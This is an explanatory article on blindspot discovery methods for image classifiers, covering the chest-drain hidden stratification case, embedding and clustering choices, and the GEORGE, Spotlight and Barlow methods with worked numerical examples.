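# Blindspot discovery methods for image classifiers

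## What a blindspot is and what a discovery method has to work with

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed set of classes. Developers usually judge it by its average accuracy on test images, but a classifier with high average accuracy can still fail repeatedly on a recognisable kind of image, which is called a blindspot. A blindspot discovery method is an algorithm that takes a trained classifier and a set of labelled images and returns groups of images that may be blindspots. A person or a language model then tries to describe each group. Many papers call these groups "slices" and the algorithms "slice discovery methods".

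Much of this literature cites a case from chest X-rays. In pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients with labels for 14 conditions. A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The dataset had no label for drains, so a radiologist labeled the pneumothorax images in the test set by hand for whether they showed one.

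The network's overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published figure for this kind of model. (AUC is the probability that the network gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it; guessing gets 0.5.) The AUC was 0.94 on pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 on those without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network did worst on untreated pneumothoraces, which can be fatal.

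Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for the general problem of a dataset containing unrecognised subsets that affect what a model learns, how well it scores in testing and what happens to patients. They expected it where a subset is rare, where its labels are poor, where its distinguishing features are subtle, or where a feature such as the drain correlates with the label without causing it. When they made dolphins rarer by removing 75% of them from a training set of everyday images, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the parent class of marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%.

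Some of this unevenness is due to chance, since any test set divided into small groups will contain a few on which the model happens to do poorly. To measure how much, the same researchers trained a network on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset in which each broad class has five subclasses. The worst subclass could score more than 30 points below its parent class. When they shuffled the subclass labels at random, the variance in performance between subclasses dropped by 66% on average. This suggests that most, but not all, of the unevenness followed real concepts.

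Not every chest X-ray classifier has the drain blindspot. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial system on 2,557 chest X-ray studies in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* and found it statistically non-inferior in every subgroup they checked, including the one defined by drains. Other models rely on the drain. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) traced a puzzling performance gap between male and female patients to this reliance. When they equalised the share of drains between the sexes in the test set, they no longer found a significant difference.

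Labels for the drain remain scarce. CheXpert, another large X-ray collection, has none, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a second network to predict them and discard the images on which that network was unsure. Hand labels also disagree. The labels that Olesen and colleagues used for ChestX-ray14 put drains in 49.5% of male and 42.8% of female pneumothorax cases, compared with the 80% above. The exact size of the effect is therefore somewhat uncertain.

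### The formal definition

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the definition that later work tends to start from. Let $f$ be a classifier, $D$ a set of labelled images and $p$ a measure of performance, such as recall (the share of images truly in a class that the classifier finds). A blindspot is a subset $\Psi$ of $D$ that is coherent, meaning that a concept a person can understand unites its images, and for which

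$$p(f, \Psi) \ll p(f, D \setminus \Psi).$$

In words, $f$ does much worse on $\Psi$ than on the rest of $D$. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) writes the required gap into the inequality as a margin $\epsilon$, chosen to suit the application, and uses 10 points of accuracy in its own experiments. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) compares images only within one true class, for example the error rate on pneumothoraces without a drain against the rate on those with one. This matters when one class is harder than another, because otherwise any attribute common in the harder class would look like a cause of failure.

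The discovery problem is then to recover the blindspots of $f$ from $f$ and $D$ alone. The method returns a list of groups of images, ordered by some measure of importance. Plumb and colleagues rule out three aids that related research depends on, namely metadata about what the images show beyond their class, tools for generating altered versions of an image, and a person to steer the search. The restriction on metadata matters most in practice. If someone had recorded which images show drains, comparing two averages would have exposed the problem, but they would have to suspect drains before thinking to record them. People are involved only at the end, when they look at the returned groups and say what the images in each have in common.

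$D$ is normally a held-out set of images the classifier did not train on. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to study, and Plumb and colleagues add that performance on held-out images is a better guide to performance in use. Memorisation also distorts how a network represents its training images. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier of young and old faces whose training set contains few older women. The network may memorise those few and represent them quite differently from older women in new images.

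Holding images out limits the number of errors a discovery method can use. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes 500 errors on 10,000 held-out images, and a rare blindspot may account for only a handful of them. The shortage is worst for methods that use only the errors, such as *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), which clusters the misclassified held-out images.

### Embeddings and clusters

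Discovery methods work on an embedding of each image, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes. The numbers serve as coordinates in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where similar images tend to lie close together. Raw pixels are a poor basis for finding similar images, because two photographs of the same zebra, one shifted slightly to the left, can differ at almost every pixel.

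Such a list can come from the classifier under test. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last hidden layer produces the classifier's own features, the list from which a simple final step computes the class scores. In ResNet-18, a common small network, this list has 512 entries. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) bases its method on the observation that similar inputs tend to get similar features at this layer, so related errors should be close together.

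CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the usual alternative. It has one network for images and one for text, and both output vectors with the same number of dimensions, scaled to length 1. The networks are trained together on captioned images so that the vectors for an image and its own caption are close together and those for mismatched pairs are far apart. The smaller the angle between two vectors, the better the match. A discovery method can therefore compare an image of a zebra directly with the phrase "a photo of a zebra", or a group of images with thousands of candidate descriptions.

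Once the images are points, a clustering algorithm can sort them into groups without labels for the groups. The simplest is k-means. It places $k$ centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran it on the network's features for the pneumothorax images, with $k$ from 2 to 5, and picked out a pair of clusters with very different error rates. In the high-error cluster 17% of the images showed a drain, and in the low-error cluster 84% did. The algorithm had roughly recovered what the radiologist had found by eye. It did not work on a second dataset, of bone X-rays, where images with metal implants, which the network classified unusually well, made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

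Most later methods replace k-means with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as drawn from several bell-shaped clouds. Cloud $j$ has a centre $\mu_j$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$ that sets its width and tilt, and a weight $\alpha_j$, the share of the data it accounts for. If $\mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$ is the density of cloud $j$ at point $z$, the probability that an image with embedding $z$ came from that cloud is

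$$P(j \mid z) = \frac{\alpha_j \, \mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}{\sum_n \alpha_n \, \mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_n, \Sigma_n)}.$$

If two clouds have equal weight, an image at a point where the first has density 0.3 and the second 0.1 belongs to the first with probability 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 75%. The fitting procedure alternates between computing these probabilities for every image and using them to re-estimate each cloud's centre, shape and weight. Unlike k-means, the model can fit long, thin clusters and clusters of very different sizes, and it gives borderline images a probability for each cluster instead of assigning them to one.

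A mixture model fitted to embeddings alone groups images by similarity, without regard to the classifier's errors. A blindspot discovery method must also take those errors into account. It can rank the finished clusters by error, cluster on the classifier's predictions as well as the embeddings, or cluster only the misclassified images.

### Three choices

Plumb and colleagues describe a discovery method by three decisions: which embedding to use, whether to reduce its dimension, and what shape of region to look for. Olesen and colleagues later added to this list. Some of the best-known methods compare as follows.

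| Method | Embedding | Reduction | Shape of region |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means test (2020) | Classifier's own features | None | Area around a cluster centre |
| GEORGE (2020) | Mainly the classifier's own features | UMAP, to 1 or 2 dimensions, or none | Gaussian clouds |
| Spotlight (2021) | Classifier's own features | None | A ball |
| Barlow (2021) | Features of a separate, adversarially robust network | None | Branches of a decision tree |
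| Domino (2022) | CLIP | PCA, to 128 dimensions | Gaussian clouds |
| Failure directions (2022) | CLIP | None | One side of a flat boundary |
| PlaneSpot (2022) | Classifier's own features | scvis, to 2 dimensions | Gaussian clouds |

The embedding limits every later step, because no clustering algorithm can separate images that the embedding places together. There is a good argument for using the classifier's own features in cases like the drain. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that a model that relies on a feature to make its predictions will probably encode that feature. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue against using them, because training pushes a network to ignore whatever seems irrelevant to the label, so its features may suppress the irregularities that cause its errors. They instead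 describe each X-ray by how its signal divides between coarse and fine detail. Clusters of these profiles differed in AUC by more than random groups of the same size and class balance did, sometimes by nearly twice as much.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different failures. A classifier that relies on a drain must encode it, but it may not encode the noise pattern of a particular scanner. Using CLIP avoids depending on the classifier, but CLIP is limited by its own training data, so Liu and colleagues use a biomedical version for X-rays.

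Dimensionality reduction replaces a long list of numbers with a shorter one. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the data vary most. UMAP and scvis are nonlinear methods designed to keep neighbouring points close together, and they can reduce the data to two dimensions for plotting. One reason to reduce is that it leaves fewer values to estimate. The covariance matrix of a single Gaussian has 131,328 separate entries in 512 dimensions, often more than there are images, but only three in two dimensions. However, reduction can lose a blindspot. A rare concept adds little to the overall variation, so PCA can drop the one direction that would have set it apart.

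The shape of the region determines which patterns a method can express. A flat boundary suits a single contrast that runs through a whole class, such as older men against older women. A mixture of clusters suits several unrelated blindspots if the images in each lie close together. None of these shapes is guaranteed to match a human concept. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) makes this criticism of methods that define their groups as regions of an embedding space.

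Clustering a classifier's features sometimes reveals a shortcut that was not known before. Olesen and colleagues examined a classifier's predictions of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. They reduced its features to 128 numbers with an extra trained layer and fitted a Gaussian mixture, handling images with and without the condition separately. After looking through the best and worst clusters, they suspected that heart monitor cables explained the difference in performance, and labelled 100 random images from each cluster to check. Among patients without atelectasis, 95% of the images in the worst cluster showed cables, against 10% in the best. Among patients with it, the figures were 50% in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. The classifier had apparently learned to take cables as a sign of disease.

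### High error and coherence

Eyuboglu and colleagues state that any discovery method should return groups that are coherent and have a high error rate. It is easy to meet one of these demands while missing the other.

High error alone is easy to achieve. The images a classifier got wrong have an error rate of 100%, but they usually share no theme, so a developer can do little with them. When d'Eon and colleagues looked at the worst mistakes of a network that predicted gender from faces, they found a mix of hidden faces, bad lighting, blurred shots and faces partly out of the frame. For a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the worst mistakes included a photograph of a squirrel holding a piece of pizza, labelled "pizza". The spectral clusters of Halimi and colleagues are a less obvious example of the same problem. The X-rays in them share a measurable property,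 but visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the gaps in performance, so it is doubtful that the clusters count as blindspots in the sense defined above.

Coherence alone is not enough either, since a classifier may do very well on a clear group such as "zebras". A group can also appear to meet both demands and still mislead. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that is 90% accurate on images of zebras with people. If the dataset holds 200 such images, the classifier gets 20 wrong, and a method might return exactly those 20. All 20 show a zebra and a person, but their error rate is 100% only because the method selected images the classifier got wrong. Someone who saw only this group would naturally conclude that the classifier cannot handle zebras with people at all.

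Those 20 images meet the literal definition of a blindspot, because they are a coherent set on which the classifier performs far worse than on the rest. To exclude such sets, the definition must require $\Psi$ to contain every image in $D$ that fits the concept, including those the classifier gets right. The version in *Domino* does this by comparing all images that have an attribute with all that lack it. The equivalent check for a returned group is to describe its theme in words, gather images that match the description regardless of how the classifier did on them, and measure accuracy on those images. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera et al., 2023) applied this check to descriptions that people wrote after looking at returned groups, and found that some were wrong. A discovery method cannot run the check on its own, because it has no label for which images show zebras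 with people.

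## GEORGE and Spotlight: searching the classifier's own features

GEORGE and Spotlight, two of the earliest discovery methods, search the classifier's own features for blindspots. GEORGE divides each class into clusters and measures accuracy on each cluster. Spotlight instead moves a ball through the feature space until it reaches a region where the classifier does badly.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, built GEORGE, which they first released in 2020, to repair classifiers as well as to diagnose them. Two of them had worked on the chest-drain study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. They assume that each class consists of subclasses nobody has labelled, as the class "pneumothorax" consists of images with and without a drain. If $y$ is the class label of an image $x$ and $z$ its unknown subclass, they want a classifier $f$ for which the accuracy on the worst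 subclass,

$$\min_c \; P(f(x) = y \mid z = c),$$

is as high as possible.

### Why a weak subclass should show up in the features

The network computes its class scores from its features alone, so it would be equally accurate on two subclasses of the same class if their features had the same distribution. If it is less accurate on one subclass, the feature distributions must differ, and a larger accuracy gap requires a larger difference.

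Sohoni and colleagues illustrate this with two subclasses of equal size, where the network is 90% accurate on the first and 60% accurate on the second. With 100 images in each, the network gets 150 right, 90 of them (60%) from the first subclass, and 50 wrong, 40 of them (80%) from the second. Sorting the images by whether the network got them right therefore partly recovers the subclasses.

The result is weaker when the subclasses differ in size. If the first had 950 images and the second 50, the same accuracies would produce 115 errors, and only 20 of them (17%) would come from the second subclass. That is well above its 5% share of the class, but someone looking through the errors would still mostly see images from the first. By this argument, the network also scores a weak subclass differently from the rest, but the subclass could still shade smoothly into its neighbours instead of forming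 a cluster.

Sohoni and colleagues give two reasons why a classifier might do poorly on a subclass, one of which is that the subclass may be inherently hard because its images resemble those of another class. They define the inherent hardness of a task as the lowest worst-subclass error that any classifier of a given type could reach. No training procedure can get below that limit, so the developer needs a more flexible network or more informative images.

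The other reason is imbalance. Standard training minimises the average loss over all images, and a rare subclass hardly affects this average. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. In their example, images have only two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first class has a large subclass centred on (−4, −4) and a small one centred on (4, −2). The second class has a large subclass centred on (4, 4) and a small one centred on (−4, 2). As the small subclasses become rarer, standard training approaches the rule "second class if $x_1 + x_2 > 0$". This works for both large subclasses but fails on both small ones, because $x_1 + x_2$ is 2 at the centre of the first class's small subclass and −2 at the centre of the second's. The rule "second class if $4x_2 - x_1 > 0$" gets all four right, and training that used subclass labels to minimise the loss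 on the worst subclass would find it.

### From features to clusters

GEORGE looks for the subclasses in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the class labels in the usual way and compute the last-layer features of every training image.
2. Reduce the features to two numbers with UMAP, or to a single number explained below.
3. Take each class separately and fit Gaussian mixtures with 2 to 10 clusters. Keep the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score.
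4. Split each of these clusters into five. Keep a piece as a cluster of its own if its silhouette score is better than the same images had before the split and it is not too small.

The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For one image, let $a$ be the average distance to the other images in its cluster and $b$ the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The score is

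$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

An image with $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ scores 0.75. The score approaches 1 for an image deep inside a tight cluster and is negative for an image closer to a neighbouring cluster than to its own.

The fourth step is needed because k-means and ordinary Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. These clusters are often the rare subclasses on which the classifier does badly. Starting with a very large number of clusters does not solve the problem, because it splits meaningful groups. In a test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the worst digit after retraining was 96.3% with 5 clusters per class and 90.8% with 100.

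Sohoni and colleagues call the single number in step 2 the loss component. It is the part of the feature vector perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, so it measures how far an image lies on the right or wrong side. GEORGE chooses between UMAP and the loss component by silhouette score, and it chose the loss component on two of the four test datasets. With the loss component, each cluster is an interval on a line, and step 4 does not apply. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially picks out the images that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. They call it a crude but effective heuristic for datasets where the network misclassifies a rare subclass far more often than the rest. It is less convincing as a way to discover blindspots, because the network can get images equally wrong for unrelated reasons.

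### How closely the clusters matched known subclasses

One of the four datasets, Waterbirds, shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water, and 95% of the birds in the training set have the matching background. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task was to tell blond people from everyone else, and only 6% of the blond faces are men. For the handwritten digits dataset, the task was to tell whether a digit was below 5, with 95% of the 8s removed. ISIC contains images of benign and malignant skin lesions, and 48% of the benign images include a brightly coloured patch that makes them easy to classify.

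On Waterbirds, every run produced a cluster containing at least 91% of the water birds on land, but these birds could make up as little as 19% of the cluster, compared with 5% of the whole class. On CelebA, the cluster contained at least 88% of the blond men, but they could make up as little as 14% of it. A person looking through that cluster would see mostly blond women and could easily overlook the men.

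The ISIC clusters were much purer, and they exposed a blindspot that was not among the subclasses the researchers had started with. At least 99% of the images in one cluster had no patch. In 70% of runs the patch-free images split further, and in one of the resulting clusters at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. Sohoni and colleagues then used the dataset's records to measure performance on the biopsied lesions directly. The network's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 on images without the patch and 0.875 on lesions that had needed a biopsy.

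A developer who has no subclass labels can estimate accuracy on the worst subclass by computing accuracy on the worst cluster. For classifiers with standard training, the estimated and true accuracies were as follows.

| Dataset | Worst known subclass | Worst cluster | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.8% | 97.3% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| Digits | 93.9% | 92.3% | 98.2% |
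| ISIC (AUC) | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.957 |

Accuracy on the worst cluster predicted accuracy on the worst subclass much better than overall accuracy did, with less than half the error on average. But it was 13.5 points too high on Waterbirds and 16.4 on CelebA, the datasets with the most severe blindspots, probably because the clusters there contained so many easy images. On the digits it was slightly too low because some runs put 7s written with a crossbar in their own small cluster, where the network was less than 90% accurate. This weakness doesn't show up under the digit labels, which group all 7s together.

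In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used clusters in a similar way on chest X-rays, but with CLIP features and the classifier's predictions. They found groups with under 60% accuracy that a breakdown by age, sex and other recorded attributes did not reveal.

### Retraining on the clusters

The second half of GEORGE trains a new classifier to minimise the average loss on the worst cluster. This raised worst-subclass accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, and lowered overall accuracy by one to two points. The gain in worst-subclass accuracy on the digits was about two points. The same training procedure reached 89.3% on CelebA when it used the true subclass labels instead of the clusters, so the clusters achieved about a quarter of the gain possible there.

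The gain of up to 22 points that Sohoni and colleagues advertise comes from a variation on the Waterbirds experiment. Researchers use a separate set of validation images to decide which version of a network to keep from a training run. The Waterbirds validation set contains a larger share of the rare combinations than the training set does, and Sohoni and colleagues normally gave those images less weight to restore the training proportions. Without that correction, the network GEORGE produced reached 83.3%, against 60.7% for standard training under the same conditions. The algorithm still had no subclass labels, but the people who assembled the validation set knew which combinations were rare, and a developer with an unknown blindspot would not know this.

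On ISIC, retraining made no real difference. Retraining with the true patch labels did not help either, and did not even reduce the loss on the patch-free training images. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are inherently hard to classify. If so, the clusters correctly identified a weakness that this kind of retraining cannot fix.

### How Spotlight works

GEORGE has to divide up all the images, including the large regions where the classifier does well, and it handles one class at a time. d'Eon and colleagues designed Spotlight in 2021 to search only for regions of high loss, across all classes at once. It needs two things for each image $i$, its features $x_i$ and its loss $\ell_i$. A spotlight gives the image the weight

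$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the spotlight's centre and $\tau$ controls its size. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, so the spotlight is a ball with a soft edge. The algorithm looks for the centre and size that solve

$$\max_{\mu, \tau} \; \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S.$$

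Spotlight searches for the ball with the highest weighted average loss among those whose weights add up to at least $S$.

Suppose there is one feature and six images. Three images lie at 0, 1 and 2 and have losses of 1, 2 and 1. The other three lie at 10, 11 and 12 and have losses of 0.1 each. The average loss over all six is 0.72. A spotlight centred on 1 with $\tau = 0.5$ gives the first three images weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 and the rest a weight of 0. The total weight is 2, and the weighted average loss is (0.5 + 2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.5. If the minimum total weight $S$ is 2, no other spotlight does better. Without this minimum, the spotlight would shrink until it contained only the image with the highest loss, the one at 1, and the average would be 2.

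To find further spotlights, the algorithm reduces the losses it has already covered and searches again. Each loss becomes

$$\ell_i' = \left(1 - \frac{k_i}{\max_j k_j}\right) \ell_i.$$

In the example, the first three losses become 0.5, 0 and 0.5. A second spotlight can then reach an average of at most about 0.33, using a wider ball over the same three images, because the distant group still averages only 0.1. Similarly, in a test on real images with a single planted error, d'Eon and colleagues found that later spotlights tended to overlap with earlier ones and added few new images.

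In practice, the search starts with a ball that covers the whole dataset and adjusts its centre and size over 5,000 small steps. Instead of enforcing a strict minimum on the total weight, it uses a penalty that rises as the weight approaches $S$. Finding a spotlight took less than a minute on a single graphics processor, even for 50,000 images. GEORGE scales less well because its clustering time grows faster than the number of images.

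The user has to choose $S$. On a dataset of faces, the average loss was 1.51 in a spotlight covering 0.1% of the images and 0.56 in one covering 10%. The smallest spotlight was hard to describe, and the largest included many images that the classifier handled well. After comparing several sizes by eye, d'Eon and colleagues chose 2% for images. They saw no way to automate the choice, because no calculation can determine whether a spotlight has captured a meaningful set.

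### Faces, photographs and X-rays

d'Eon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to predict perceived gender on FairFace, a collection of 100,000 face photographs with roughly equal numbers from seven racial groups and two genders. They then ran Spotlight on held-out images. The first spotlight contained faces in profile or badly framed, the second mostly young children, the third many faces in shadow or partly hidden, the fourth dark-skinned faces in poor light, and the fifth Asian faces. The network's worst individual mistakes, by contrast, had no common theme.

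FairFace's age and race labels, which Spotlight did not use, show that the spotlights were skewed towards particular ages and races. D'Eon and colleagues conclude that the network does poorly on Black people and on the very young and very old. The evidence for profile views and shadows is weaker because FairFace has no labels for them. The researchers based these themes on captions they wrote after looking at the images, and they call such findings subjective. They did not collect profile views in general and measure the network's accuracy on them, so it may classify most of them correctly.

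Spotlight's designers also ran GEORGE on the same network and looked at the three clusters with the highest loss. The faces in each cluster all had the same gender label, because GEORGE clusters each class separately, but they had little else in common. One cluster included several people with glasses. The designers were judging a competitor to their own method, but the result is consistent with the low purity that Sohoni and colleagues reported for CelebA.

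On ImageNet, d'Eon and colleagues tested a publicly available ResNet-18. The spotlights cut across classes, showing cluttered workplaces, tools and toys, animals hidden in foliage, food and people posing, and dogs outdoors. Each contained images with many different, easily confused labels. In a picture of someone at work, for example, the correct label might refer to the person, the task or an object in the room. This points to a problem with the labels as much as with the network, and d'Eon and colleagues suggest that a developer might switch to a classifier that can give an image several labels. GEORGE could not run on this dataset because its clustering failed with only 50 images per class. Even with more images, it could not have found groups that span classes, because it only subdivides each class.

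Spotlight's results were ambiguous on a dataset of about 6,000 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or healthy. It picked out images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both kinds were also easy to spot among the images with the highest losses. d'Eon and colleagues could not tell whether the other spotlights had a medical theme, because none of them had expertise in radiology. They also worried that a network trained on so few images might not have learned meaningful features.

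To test Spotlight without relying on captions, researchers planted errors in a set of 3,000 ImageNet images. The set had 10 broad classes, each with six subclasses of 50 images, such as Chihuahuas within dogs. In each of 600 trials, they gave every image in one subclass a random class label, so that the network appeared to fail on that subclass. They scored each method by its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the returned group that belongs to the planted subclass) and recall (the share of the planted subclass that the returned group contains). Spotlight scored around 0.7. An ordinary Gaussian mixture with 60 clusters sometimes matched it but often did much worse, and GEORGE scored lowest.

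This test put GEORGE at a disadvantage because random labels spread the planted subclass over all ten classes, so no cluster within a single class could contain all of it. The test was easier than a real search in one respect, because the network had not trained on the wrong labels and its features still kept the planted subclass together. A network that fails on a subclass because it never learned to recognise it may not group that subclass's images together.

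### The limits of the classifier's own features

d'Eon and colleagues expect Spotlight to have trouble with a network that has learned to recognise the backgrounds in Waterbirds instead of the birds. Its features would mostly describe the background, and a spotlight could do little to separate one type of bird from another.

Sohoni and colleagues also tried replacing the classifier's own features with features from BiT, a network that other researchers had trained on a very large collection of images. On CelebA, this raised the purity of the best cluster for blond men from 14% to 93%, and retraining on the new clusters raised worst-subclass accuracy to 87.3%, almost as high as with the true labels. On the other three datasets, BiT did worse than the classifier's own features, and on the digits the rare 8s never formed their own cluster. GEORGE could not have chosen the right features automatically,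 because the BiT clusters had lower silhouette scores even on CelebA.

*Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018), a forerunner of both methods, had already compared a classifier's own features with those of an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. Kim and colleagues trained a simple model, the auditor, to predict from an image's embedding how wrong a gender classifier would be. They used the predictions to correct the classifier and then repeated the process. In the first round, the images with the highest scores were all of women. In the second, they were all of dark-skinned women, although the auditor had no labels for skin colour. The corrections reduced the error rate on dark-skinned women from 39.8% to 12.5% with the autoencoder's embedding and to 13.6% with the classifier's last layer. Kim and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder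 preserves details such as skin colour that a gender classifier may discard. However, the test set had only about 90 dark-skinned women, so the difference between the two embeddings amounts to one person.

Later comparisons have favoured GEORGE over Spotlight. Konforti and colleagues tested both on ordinary networks and four datasets, measuring the share of the ten top-ranked images in a group that belonged to the true blindspot. The averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.64 for GEORGE and from 0 to 0.25 for Spotlight. Spotlight had also scored low in the 2022 paper on Domino, but d'Eon and colleagues had objected that the score did not match their own experience. They suspected that the experiments had moved the spotlight in steps too small for it to reach the regions of high loss.

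## Barlow: rules built from visual features that people can inspect

GEORGE and Spotlight return groups of images, and a person then has to work out what each group has in common. Barlow, introduced in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), instead starts from visual features that a person can look at, then finds short rules that link those features to a classifier's errors. One rule is that a standard ImageNet classifier misses purses more often when an image scores low on a feature that seems to respond to buckles.

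### Features from a robust network

Barlow does not use the classifier's own features. It uses those of a separate ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which makes a network resist small changes to an image. If $h_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$ and $\ell$ is its loss, this training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \le \rho} \ell(h_\theta(x'), y) \right].$$

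For each training image $x$, the procedure searches for the altered version $x'$ within distance $\rho$ of $x$ that has the highest loss, then adjusts the network to reduce that loss. Barlow's network used $\rho = 3$. A change of that size, spread evenly over a typical input image, shifts each colour value by less than 1% of its range.

In a standard network, changes too faint for a person to notice can greatly alter the features. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted an image until its features nearly matched those of a completely different image, yet it looked almost unchanged. This sensitivity makes single features hard to visualise. When they adjusted an image to maximise one feature of a standard network, the result often looked meaningless, because the adjustments could raise the feature without producing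 anything recognisable. Adversarial training makes a network robust to many of these faint changes, and the same procedure on a robust network produced recognisable patterns. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) had also reported that the pixels that most affect a robust network's loss line up with edges and other details that people notice.

Robust networks are less accurate than standard ones. Barlow's robust network misclassified 72.8% of the purses in ImageNet's training set, compared with 30.9% for a standard ResNet-50. Developers are therefore more likely to deploy the standard network, and Barlow can analyse it using the robust network's features. But those features describe the images, and the classifier being tested may not contain similar ones.

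### Three ways to picture a feature

The robust network has 2,048 unnamed features. Barlow shows a person the six images with the highest value for a feature, but these images often have several things in common. In one example, all six contained sky, water and ground.

A heatmap shows where in each image the feature is active. The network computes each feature by averaging a coarse grid of values, one for each part of the image. To make the heatmap, Barlow rescales this grid to run from 0 to 1 and stretches it over the image. In the landscape example, the heatmaps highlighted the ground.

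The heatmaps for some features are also ambiguous. In a set of monkey pictures, they covered the body in one image, the tail in another and the face in a third. In such cases, Barlow uses a "feature attack", which changes a real image over 500 small steps to raise the feature's value. The attack exaggerated the monkeys' limbs and tails, which suggests that the feature responds to them.

### From features to rules

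Barlow analyses one class at a time, grouping images by either label or prediction. Grouping by label collects every image labelled "purse", for example, so the errors are purses that the classifier missed. Grouping by prediction collects every image that the classifier called a purse, so the errors are other things it mistook for one. Barlow then computes the mutual information between each feature and failure, which measures how much knowing the feature's value reduces uncertainty about whether the classifier got the image wrong, and keeps the 20 features with the highest values.

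Next, Barlow fits a decision tree to predict failure from those 20 features. The tree splits the images in two by comparing one feature with a threshold, and it can split each group again. The final groups are called leaves. Singla and colleagues limit the tree to three levels because people can keep only a few pieces of information in mind at once. The path to a leaf is a rule with at most three conditions, such as "feature 1456 is below 0.3641".

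Two numbers describe a leaf $l$. Its error rate, $ER(l)$, is the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong. Its error coverage, $EC(l)$, is the share of all the group's errors that fall in the leaf. A leaf holding a single misclassified image has an error rate of 100% but explains almost nothing, so Barlow ranks leaves by the product of the two numbers, the importance value:

$$IV(l) = ER(l) \times EC(l).$$

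Plumb and colleagues later ordered the groups of their own method in the same way. Adding up the importance values gives the average leaf error rate of the whole tree:

$$ALER = \sum_l ER(l) \times EC(l).$$

The ALER is the average, over all misclassified images, of the error rate of the leaf each image falls into. At least one leaf must have an error rate this high or higher. Comparing the ALER with the base error rate, the error rate of the whole group, shows how much the tree has concentrated the errors.

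### The purse rule in numbers

The standard ResNet-50 had a base error rate of 30.85% on purses. In the leaf where the buckle feature was below 0.3641, the error rate was 41.79%, and this leaf held 64.09% of the errors. Its importance value is 0.4179 × 0.6409, or about 0.268. The tree had one split, so the other leaf contributed the rest of the 0.3433 ALER, about 0.0755. That leaf held the remaining 35.91% of the errors, so its error rate was 0.0755 / 0.3591, or about 21%.

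With about 1,300 images in the class, this means roughly 257 errors among the 615 purses with a low value for the buckle feature and 144 among the other 685. The gap between the two error rates is about eight standard errors, too large to result from picking the best of 2,048 features by luck. Even so, the classifier recognised 58% of the purses in the low-buckle leaf, and knowing an image's leaf removes only about 4% of the uncertainty about whether the classifier got it wrong.

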